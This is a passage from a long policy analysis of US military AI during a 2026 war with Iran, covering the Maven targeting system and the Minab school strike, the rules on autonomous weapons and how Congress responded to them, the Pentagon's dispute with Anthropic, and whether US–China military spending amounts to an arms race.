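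Palantir's claims need more caution because the company sells the system. It says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from the 20,000 reported in May 2025, that would make 80,000 a year later, but Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that there were "over 50 thousand". A speaker at a Palantir event said that a system makes an adversary obsolete if it cuts the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to seconds. But Iran was still able to launch drones and missiles at data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked how Maven had performed in the war.

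### The school in Minab

Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School on the first day of the war, while children were in class. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. A local prosecutor put the toll at 156, and in May Klare put it at over 170.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would require. The mission worked without American evidence because Washington did not answer its requests for information or a meeting.

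The UN mission passages quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) support the finding that US forces meant to hit the school building and were reckless about checking what it was. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the mission's view that they had not done "everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective". This is a serious charge, but it differs from saying that commanders knew they were attacking a school. *UN Report*, published by Antiwar.com, an outlet that campaigns against American wars, goes further than the passages it quotes when it says that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building".

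The United States has changed its account of the school attack but has not admitted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran without offering evidence. In May Cooper told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". The military opened an inquiry in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, said the results had not yet been released. The United States also denies carrying out a strike that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, though the mission held it responsible.

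Outdated intelligence is the most likely cause of the strike on the Minab school. The building had once been part of a military complex, and civil society groups cited by the mission blamed a failure to check old information. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti, summarises a more detailed account from Bloomberg. According to that account, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets years before the war noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose its targets, so commanders never received the note. Vesti has an interest in publicising American mistakes, but its summary is consistent with the mission's conclusions.

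No investigator has publicly shown that Maven selected the school or that Claude recommended it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the mistake predated the war and would also have misled an officer choosing targets without AI. Lack of time is also a weak explanation, because the site had been under review for years.

That doesn't rule out a role for the software. The Maven Smart System's main purpose is to bring scattered information together, and here a vital piece was missing from the relevant database. An outdated entry may look more trustworthy when it appears on the same map as that morning's drone video. Investigators would need to know which records the officers opened, what label the software displayed and whether anyone looked at a recent image to determine whether AI played a part. The Pentagon may have that information but has not released it.

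### Approval, veto and the new targeting doctrine

A human's control over a strike depends on what happens when the human does nothing. A distracted officer stops an attack if each strike needs the officer's approval, but lets it go ahead if the officer only has a veto.

According to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported the change on 25 June. SoftwareSeni interprets the doctrine as moving commanders from starting strikes to supervising strikes that AI starts, sometimes with only seconds to veto them. If so, this would be the clearest step towards hyperwar in any known American policy. But SoftwareSeni is a software company writing about a news report on a document the public cannot read. Its article also describes the commander as supervising AI "target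 recommendations", which someone would still have to act on before a strike.

Public statements do not settle whether the new doctrine sets an approval rule or a veto. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). His remark is compatible with either. Some Democrats objected that the military was ignoring guardrails. Cooper's promise about final decisions is more specific, but he made it in March, before the new doctrine existed.

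Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their argument that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a university and two policy institutes, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group ARI, makes the same case more strongly, arguing that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision into "rubber-stamping".

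These critics are reasoning from how people behave under pressure. Neither they nor their opponents have measurements from the Iran campaign. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this. The share of recommendations that officers rejected would be better evidence. An officer who rejected one in ten was probably exercising judgment, but if an officer rejected none in a thousand, either the software was excellent or the officer had no real role in the decision.

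Based on public information, Epic Fury was not hyperwar. The president ordered it, and by every official account people checked the labels, chose the weapons and gave the orders. An officer who has 14 minutes for a target instead of 43 still makes a decision. But a single AI system could influence more strikes in this campaign than in the war in Ukraine. Russia's Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia appear to have picked their own targets, but only in a few attacks. Maven supported a campaign against 13,000 targets, with people making the final decisions. If those people approved almost everything they saw, the campaign was closer to hyperwar than Cooper's description suggests.

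### What the Pentagon learned

On 9 March, nine days after the first strikes, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Every combatant command was already using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The decision to expand Maven came too early to be a considered lesson of the war, but combat gave officials a strong argument for a policy they already had. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network in fiscal 2027.

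By May, Stanley considered it settled that AI-enabled warfare works. He told Congress that the issue now was how to extend it to more than three million users. Some of his lessons came from the fighting. Iran's attacks on data centres showed that an enemy can target the computers AI depends on, and the Pentagon plans small data centres that troops can easily move and replace. He also cited China's spending on energy and computing, but he was asking Congress for investment at the time.

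Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, quotes a similar comparison from Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general. Coffman said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, while the United States does not. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. That would be a narrow kind of autonomous weapon system, and Probasco and colleagues found almost no Chinese requests for software that would decide when to fire.

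Stanley's written statement gives figures for targets, users, data and the time it takes to award a contract, but none for misidentified targets, rejected recommendations or civilian deaths. This is partly because a computer can record the time of every order automatically, whereas finding a mistake may require someone to visit the site, which in this war was in enemy territory. But the administration had also tried to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Congress had ordered the centre created in 2018 to develop training and doctrine that would reduce civilian deaths.

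At this scale, a small difference in accuracy means many more mistakes. If the military correctly identified 99.9 per cent of 13,000 targets, it misidentified 13. At 99 per cent, it would have misidentified 130. A commander who sees only how many targets the force hits each day cannot tell which of these accuracy rates it is achieving.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting process since Minab and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. A program that compared old target files with recent satellite images might well detect a playground where the file listed a barracks. It would be even more useful if it had access to the tool in which, according to Bloomberg, an analyst had already recorded the change at Minab.

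## How the US rewrote its rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover the software that helped officers choose targets in Iran, because that software recommends strikes but is not itself a weapon. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, which made it due on 3 September. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

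### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets requirements for human judgment, testing and approval. It distinguishes autonomous weapon systems from semi-autonomous ones, which can attack only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides, as Human Rights Watch (2023) complained. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. This is sensible up to a point, because a gun shooting at missiles over open sea needs less supervision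 than a drone looking for trucks in a town. But with such a flexible rule, outsiders could hardly ever prove that the Pentagon had broken it.

The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to counter it. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator.

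Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second.

Many weapons are exempt from this review. The Pentagon has not ruled publicly on the examples in the table, so the right-hand column gives what the 2023 text implies.

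| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV | Outside the directive, because the operator guides it by hand |
| AI-guided FPV | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Autonomous, but exempt because it is defensive, supervised and aimed at objects |
| Attack drone that picks its own target, like the Russian Molniya | Senior review before development and before use |
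| Maven Smart System | Outside the directive, because it is not a weapon |

The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. If it did, the three senior officials would have nothing to review, and ships could not let their guns fire at missiles unaided. A Pentagon official encouraged the mistaken belief in June 2026, when he or she cited the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

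The review may still have kept such weapons out of service. In Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no public report contradicts this. But the Pentagon has never confirmed it, and a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three officials have approved many weapons, rejected many or reviewed hardly any.

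The line between the two kinds of weapon can also be unclear. An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against tanks it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, the tanks could by then be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres. Drones searching that area would probably attack any tank they found, and it is unclear whether that tank would count as one the operator had selected.

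Some drones could also do more than their users allow. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. The directive requires senior review if the military turns such a drone into an autonomous weapon, so on paper the military could not remove the operator's approval with a software update alone.

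### What changed in 2023

Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) compares the revised directive with the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Scharre led the group that drafted the original, so he knew what each clause was for, but he also had a stake in the directive. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | The same |
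| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Modified weapons | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Those protecting bases and craft with people present | Also those far from the base they protect, and those protecting uncrewed craft |
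| AI | No specific principles | Must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, and relevant staff must be able to understand and audit it |

The Pentagon loosened the rule most clearly in its exemption for defensive weapons. Under the 2012 rules, people near a malfunctioning gun could walk over and switch it off. The Pentagon can now put such a gun on an uncrewed boat without senior approval, and its supervisor may be connected to it only by a radio link that an enemy can jam. Other changes made the rule stricter, including the limit on area and the new review for modified weapons. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits on area or time.

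Human Rights Watch also considered the 2023 directive weaker because it replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". The change probably matters little, since the 2012 directive already used "will" for its testing rules and the 2023 one uses "must" for senior approval.

Officials played down the changes. One, quoted by DoD ManTech, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not alter the approval requirements. But the update did make those requirements harder to overlook. Before 2023, as Scharre points out, a weapon could pass through the purchasing system without anyone having to ask whether it needed senior review. Staff must now record whether it does, and a new working group helps to prepare the reviews.

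The Pentagon can also waive most of the review. In 2012 it let the deputy secretary of defense waive every requirement except the legal review in cases of urgent military need. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic reports that the 2023 revision kept a waiver for urgent need. Congress has since addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A commander who urgently needed a new weapon in wartime could therefore ask for a waiver without waiting for a rule change.

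### Memorandum 11

Trump ordered the update to Directive 3000.09 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum's general policy tells them to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That phrase isn't in the paragraph about Directive 3000.09, but it applies indirectly because the new directive has to be consistent with the general policy.

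The same policy calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. It also keeps commanders accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. The Pentagon could therefore comply by shortening the senior review, improving the tests, or both, and only the new text will show which it chose.

The Pentagon may have missed the September deadline or issued the directive without publishing it. Withholding the directive would break with practice, since the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release. The memorandum did separately order a classified annex on sensitive issues.

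Trump also wants the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The first version lasted more than ten years, and the AI in weapons has changed a great deal since it was issued. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Annual reviews would help keep the directive current, but they would also give an administration a chance each year to drop any requirement it found inconvenient.

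Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, is not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders do have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops. But officials had acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which describes an October report by a congressional watchdog.

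### The response in Congress

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought 90 days was too short to study the risks. On 12 June Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He argued that the United States could lose its bases in a country if a weapon killed civilians or allied soldiers there by mistake, so an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He also asked whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week, before the deadline.

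The Senate Armed Services Committee went further by writing human control into its draft of the annual defence policy act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record how weapons selected targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

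The committee approved this framework on 10 June, with its Republican majority accepting text drawn mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The framework also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Kelly's provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

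"Ultimate human responsibility" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for an attack on a target that no person saw, just as a captain is responsible for a collision while he is asleep. The committee did not ban autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its framework gives more work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds.

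The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed but covers more kinds of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee would extend the directive to AI that supports decisions about using force, including programs that plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, as Maven does. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change". He said that planners with different expertise normally check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to tell how an AI system reached its recommendation.

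As of early December, Congress had not finished the defense act, so neither committee's proposal was law. The negotiators could drop the human-control provisions or combine them. If they kept the Senate's version, a future defense secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive.

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated against the company with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

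The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the review, so a contract for "any lawful use" could cover them. Anthropic was therefore insisting on a stricter limit than the Pentagon had set for itself.

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters choose the government, not its suppliers. A company that could restrict a model in wartime would have a say in military operations that nobody gave it. The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a developer knows a lot about where its model fails. A limit in a contract also lasts until both parties agree to change it, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own. If Congress put the review the directive requires into law, suppliers would have less reason to write their own limits.

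Memorandum 11 sided with the Pentagon. It orders agencies to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or substantially modifying AI systems that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A summary by Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that directly links the clause on disabling systems to the Anthropic dispute. The timing is consistent with that link, since Trump signed the memorandum about three months after the Pentagon acted against the company.

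### War, rivalry and domestic politics

The dates only partly support the idea that combat drove these rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | The Pentagon issues the directive |
| February 2022 | Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| January 2023 | The Pentagon issues the revised directive |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" contracts |
| 28 February 2026 | The US campaign against Iran begins |
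| 5 June 2026 | Trump orders a new update, and the House committee approves its bill |
| 10 June 2026 | The Senate committee approves its framework |

The first directive came a decade before the drone war in Ukraine, but its drafters had already thought about jamming. They required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft not choose new targets if it lost contact with its operator. Ukraine's AI-guided FPV drones would meet that requirement because their pilots pick the targets.

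The war in Ukraine had lasted 11 months when the Department of Defense revised its directive in 2023. The department attributed the revision to new technology, changes in the department and the world, and its duty to reissue directives on schedule. Officials were already discussing an update in 2022, the directive's tenth year, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. "Changes in the world" could include Ukraine, but the new clauses do not closely resemble anything that had succeeded there by then. The schedule and advances in AI are enough to explain the revision without the war.

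Domestic politics is the best explanation for the 2026 order. Hegseth began loosening the rules on AI seven weeks before the Iran campaign, so the campaign cannot have been the original cause. The memorandum mentions no war. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for relying on single suppliers, and it replaces an earlier presidential memorandum on AI.

Rivalry partly explains the change, because the memorandum also criticizes unnamed competitors for using military AI with little regard for human oversight. But it does not name China or identify any Chinese weapon or rule that the United States needs to match. Success in Iran may have made officials more confident about moving quickly, though none of the memorandum's reasons depends on that success.

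The House committee's proposal is the clearest case of lawmakers learning from the battlefield, and the lesson they drew was to control AI more tightly. Clark connected the proposal directly to the Pentagon's use of AI to plan strikes in Iran, and it covers the kind of software that officers used there. Domestic politics also affected Congress. Liang attributes the Senate's recent interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.

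None of these documents makes hyperwar American policy. The memorandum repeatedly stresses the chain of command, and the directive limits autonomous weapons in time and space. But the directive applies to one weapon at a time, while hyperwar would depend on many systems working together. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon. Under the 2023 rules, a program could recommend a thousand targets, an officer could approve each with a click, and semi-autonomous drones could attack them. The three senior officials would not need to approve any of this, even if the officer had very little time to consider each target.

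## Whether spending and deployment show an arms race

The United States and China compete in military AI, but the public record up to 2026 does not show an arms race as scholars define the term. The US budget for 2027 could partly change that conclusion, because both chambers of Congress are considering a very large increase in military spending. However, little of the increase would pay for AI, and some would replace missiles that US forces fired at Iran.

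### What counts as an arms race

Political scientists still argue over Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) sets out. The military spending of two or more states must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them rather than unrelated domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable forces and base much of their policy on each other. Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal growth. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and sometimes reaches 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent, and in a little over seven at 10 per cent.

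Other researchers define an arms race differently. Paul Diehl required both states to have raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years, while some definitions set no numerical threshold.

Many studies assume that when two established rivals build up their militaries at the same time, each is responding to the other, because motive is harder to measure than growth. Ioannis Nioutsikos proposes a slower method. He divides the history of a pair of states into periods of greater and lesser rivalry, estimates what each state would ordinarily spend in each period, and marks the years when both spent more. Historians can then look for evidence of why they did. This helps avoid mistaking two separate build-ups for a race, as could happen if China were arming against India while the United States armed against Iran.

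### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, described arms races with two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here *x* and *y* are the military spending of two states, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's spending, and *m* and *n* measure how much the cost of each state's own forces holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* cover everything else that makes a state arm, regardless of its rival's spending.

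If the first state raises its spending by 1, the second will in time raise its own by *b*/*n*, and the first will respond with a further rise of *ab*/*mn*. If *mn* is greater than *ab*, each round is smaller than the one before and spending levels off. If *ab* is greater, each round is larger and spending grows without limit.

In an illustrative case with *m* = *n* = 0.4, *a* = *b* = 0.3 and *g* = *h* = 10, both states' spending settles at 100, because at that level the upward pressure from the rival's spending (30) and other motives (10) equals the downward pressure from cost (40). Each round of reaction is 56 per cent as large as the last. If *a* and *b* rise to 0.5, each round is 156 per cent as large as the last, and both states' spending grows without limit.

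If *g* and *h* rise to 15 in the stable version, both states climb to 150, although neither reacts to the other more strongly than before. A war somewhere else can raise *g* and *h* in this way. If generals in both countries watch cheap drones destroy tanks in Ukraine and both order drones, their spending rises together without an arms race.

| Year | Stable, *g* and *h* raised to 15 | Stable, *g* and *h* raised to 30 | Runaway, *a* and *b* raised to 0.5 |
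|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 119 | 121 |
| 5 | 120 | 179 | 230 |
| 10 | 132 | 226 | 444 |
| 20 | 143 | 273 | 1,378 |

A large enough outside shock looks very much like a race at first. In the third column, spending grows by 19, 14 and 11 per cent in the first three years, which would pass both Wallace's test and Diehl's. The two paths separate clearly only later. Growth figures covering a few years therefore cannot prove a race without other evidence that each side is reacting to the other. The model also leaves out a good deal of what real governments do, such as planning ahead, bluffing and changing leaders.

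### American spending from 2017 to 2027

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, mainly because military spending on AI was too small. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of a total of more than $700 billion. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, so a state that adopts it widely is not necessarily arming.

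He still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He put AI at about 1 per cent of the defence budget. He said that senior officials called AI their top priority, but their spending showed that their actual top priority was the F-35 fighter.

Total spending did not look like a race either. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that defence requests failed for years to keep up with inflation, and says that in fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent a whole year under a stopgap budget for the first time. Senators who want more money have reason to make the situation sound bad, but a government racing a rival would not normally leave its forces on last year's budget.

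In June, House appropriators released a 2027 defense bill worth about $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate version is slightly larger, about 28 per cent above the equivalent 2026 act, which came to about $839 billion. That overstates the change, because the Pentagon also planned to use about $113 billion of one-off money in 2026. With that money included, the rise is about 13 per cent, or roughly 10 per cent after inflation, which is right at Wallace's threshold. The administration's full request of $1.5 trillion would far exceed that threshold.

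Even so, the Senate committee calculates that its bill would bring the defence budget to only 3.22 per cent of the country's economic output, well below the Cold War average. AI is not the reason the bill is so large. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions, $42 billion for ships and $14 billion for the F-35. Drones and defences against them get $6.2 billion, about 0.6 per cent of the total, so Scharre's remark about the F-35 still holds.

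Much of the munitions money is a response to the war with Iran, a third country. Mesa cites a Congressional Research Service report that using munitions in Operation Epic Fury caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". In Richardson's terms, that is a rise in *g*. The bill also responds to China. It funds long-range anti-ship missiles, which would be far more useful against China's navy than Iran's, and $1 billion in security cooperation with Taiwan and the Philippines. No one can divide the total neatly between the two causes.

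The case for an arms race might be stronger if it rested on one type of weapon. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War, and a historian who looked only at total budgets could underrate that contest. The administration's request for DAWG, the Pentagon's drone group, would have been 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion budget, about five times the share that Bloomberg Government found for AI in 2020. This comparison is rough, because some of the group's drones may contain little AI and other programmes, such as Maven, contain a lot.

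Congress has not agreed to that request. The Senate bill adds $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the administration's regular budget, the group would get about 7 per cent of what it asked for. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that by 19 November Republicans no longer expected to pass the reconciliation package that contained the rest. Many of them did not want to add to the national debt in their last weeks in power. This reluctance, which was stronger than fear of China in 2026, is a fair example of what Richardson meant by *m*.

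The Pentagon could still move money from older weapons to drones. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that Emil Michael, the research chief, said in June that the department would prioritise low-cost drones if the package failed. Moving money this way would be stronger evidence of urgency than requesting new money, because the department would have to give something up. Older programmes still have strong support, however. The House bill restored funding for the E-7 Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, after defence leaders signalled that they meant to keep it.

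### How little Chinese budgets reveal

China's government announced defence budget increases of between 6.6 and 8.1 per cent every year from 2017 to 2025. Inflation in China was low, so most of this was real growth. It was faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than his threshold for a race. The growth was also steady, and if Beijing had been reacting sharply to each American programme, some years would probably stand out.

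China's official budget leaves out some military spending, and outsiders disagree about how much. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the total for 2024 at $314 billion, about a third more than the official figure. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, estimated $711 billion for 2022, roughly three times the official figure. Part of the gap comes from adjusting for lower Chinese wages and prices, which changes the estimate of what China can buy but not what it spends.

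Hidden spending distorts the measured growth rate only if it grows faster or slower than official spending. Suppose official spending doubles in ten years, from 100 to 200, while hidden spending rises from 33 to 200. Total spending then triples, growing nearly 12 per cent a year instead of the official 7. Nobody has shown that this happened, but people outside the Chinese government cannot rule it out.

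Figures for AI alone are even weaker. In 2021 CSET estimated from procurement records that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, but researchers cannot see classified contracts. The later records described above show many small experiments but don't give a total. CEPA, a Washington research institute, lists other measures of who is ahead, such as deployed systems, research spending and manufacturing. It finds that the results are mixed but point to an American lead, and warns that people can select measures to support whatever story they want.

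Counts of deployed weapons do not fill the gap, because someone with a perfect count of drones would still know little about their software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

### Whether each side reacts to the other

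American officials have disagreed about whether the United States is in an arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who bought weapons for the Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Both wanted the United States to invest more, and each could use his description of the competition to argue for it.

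People also use the word "race" in arguments that are not about weapons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says members of Congress and companies cite a race with China as a reason to regulate American AI firms lightly. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Vice President Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Neither remark shows that the United States built a particular weapon in response to a Chinese one.

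Replicator comes closer to direct evidence of an arms race, but Hicks meant it to offset China's ships and missiles, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The officials who defended the much larger 2027 funding request talked mainly about Ukraine and Iran.

China's 2019 defence white paper blamed the United States for provoking competition among major powers and for greatly increasing its military spending. It named American work on nuclear weapons, space, cyberspace and missile defence, but not AI. The PLA's requests for ways to find American submarines and satellites are better evidence of an arms race. But a full cycle of action and reaction would also require the United States to change its submarines or its AI in response, and there is no public sign that it has.

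Scharre reports that the serving and retired Chinese officers he has spoken to were sceptical of AI but still wanted to adopt it, with people supervising it. He worries that the PLA may take greater risks with untested systems because it feels behind. If so, China is reacting to the United States, but more by lowering its standards than by spending more.

| Part of Wallace's definition | United States | China |
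|---|---|---|
| Growth above 10 per cent after inflation | Not up to 2026; about 10 per cent in 2027 if the Senate bill passes | Lower by official figures; true rate unknown |
| Growth caused by the rivalry | Partly, along with the Iran war and domestic politics | Partly, within a plan that dates from 2017 |
| Policies that depend on each other | Yes | Yes |
| Roughly comparable forces | Arguably | Arguably |

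The United States and China are in a military rivalry that involves some reaction to each other's moves. It could become an arms race if American spending kept growing at the rate proposed for 2027 and Chinese spending began to follow. One year's budget, which has not yet passed, is not enough evidence of that pattern.

### Competition without an arms race

Scharre calls the US–China competition in military AI a contest of adoption. He estimates that American and Chinese laboratories are no more than 6 to 12 months apart, while the US military is at least five, and perhaps ten, years behind the best available AI. A one-year lead in the laboratory is of no use to an army that takes five years to adopt the technology. Hegseth's order to give troops new models within 30 days would undermine this reasoning if it worked, because a lead of a few months would then start to matter. But adoption also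 involves training and reorganisation, which no order can complete in a month.

Kempkey and colleagues are more willing to call the competition a race, and write that its dynamics are "already observable". Their evidence is that wars test new weapons and that the results spread among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. This shows faster development but not who is reacting to whom, and in Richardson's model it fits a rise in *g* and *h* at least as well as a rise in *a* and *b*.

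Scharre's own article contains a more serious challenge to the spending test. Biologists use "arms race" for any runaway series of adaptations, as when a predator and its prey keep evolving to run faster. Two armed forces could likewise keep speeding up their decisions in response to each other. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Letting a weapon act without a person's approval may cost almost nothing, so this kind of race would hardly show up in a budget.

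That makes it the most likely way for two states to reach hyperwar without adopting it as a strategy. Scharre compares the danger to the First World War, when Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French research. Both sides ended up with gas, and soldiers suffered more without either army gaining much. The war in Ukraine already has something like a race in adaptation, in which jamming led to drones guided by cable or AI. The United States and China are not fighting, and there is no public example yet of either one handing a decision to software because the other had.

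Rushed development can also cause harm without any growth in spending. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which is an ordinary budget pressure. Scharre advises governments to avoid talk of a race because it adds to such pressure.

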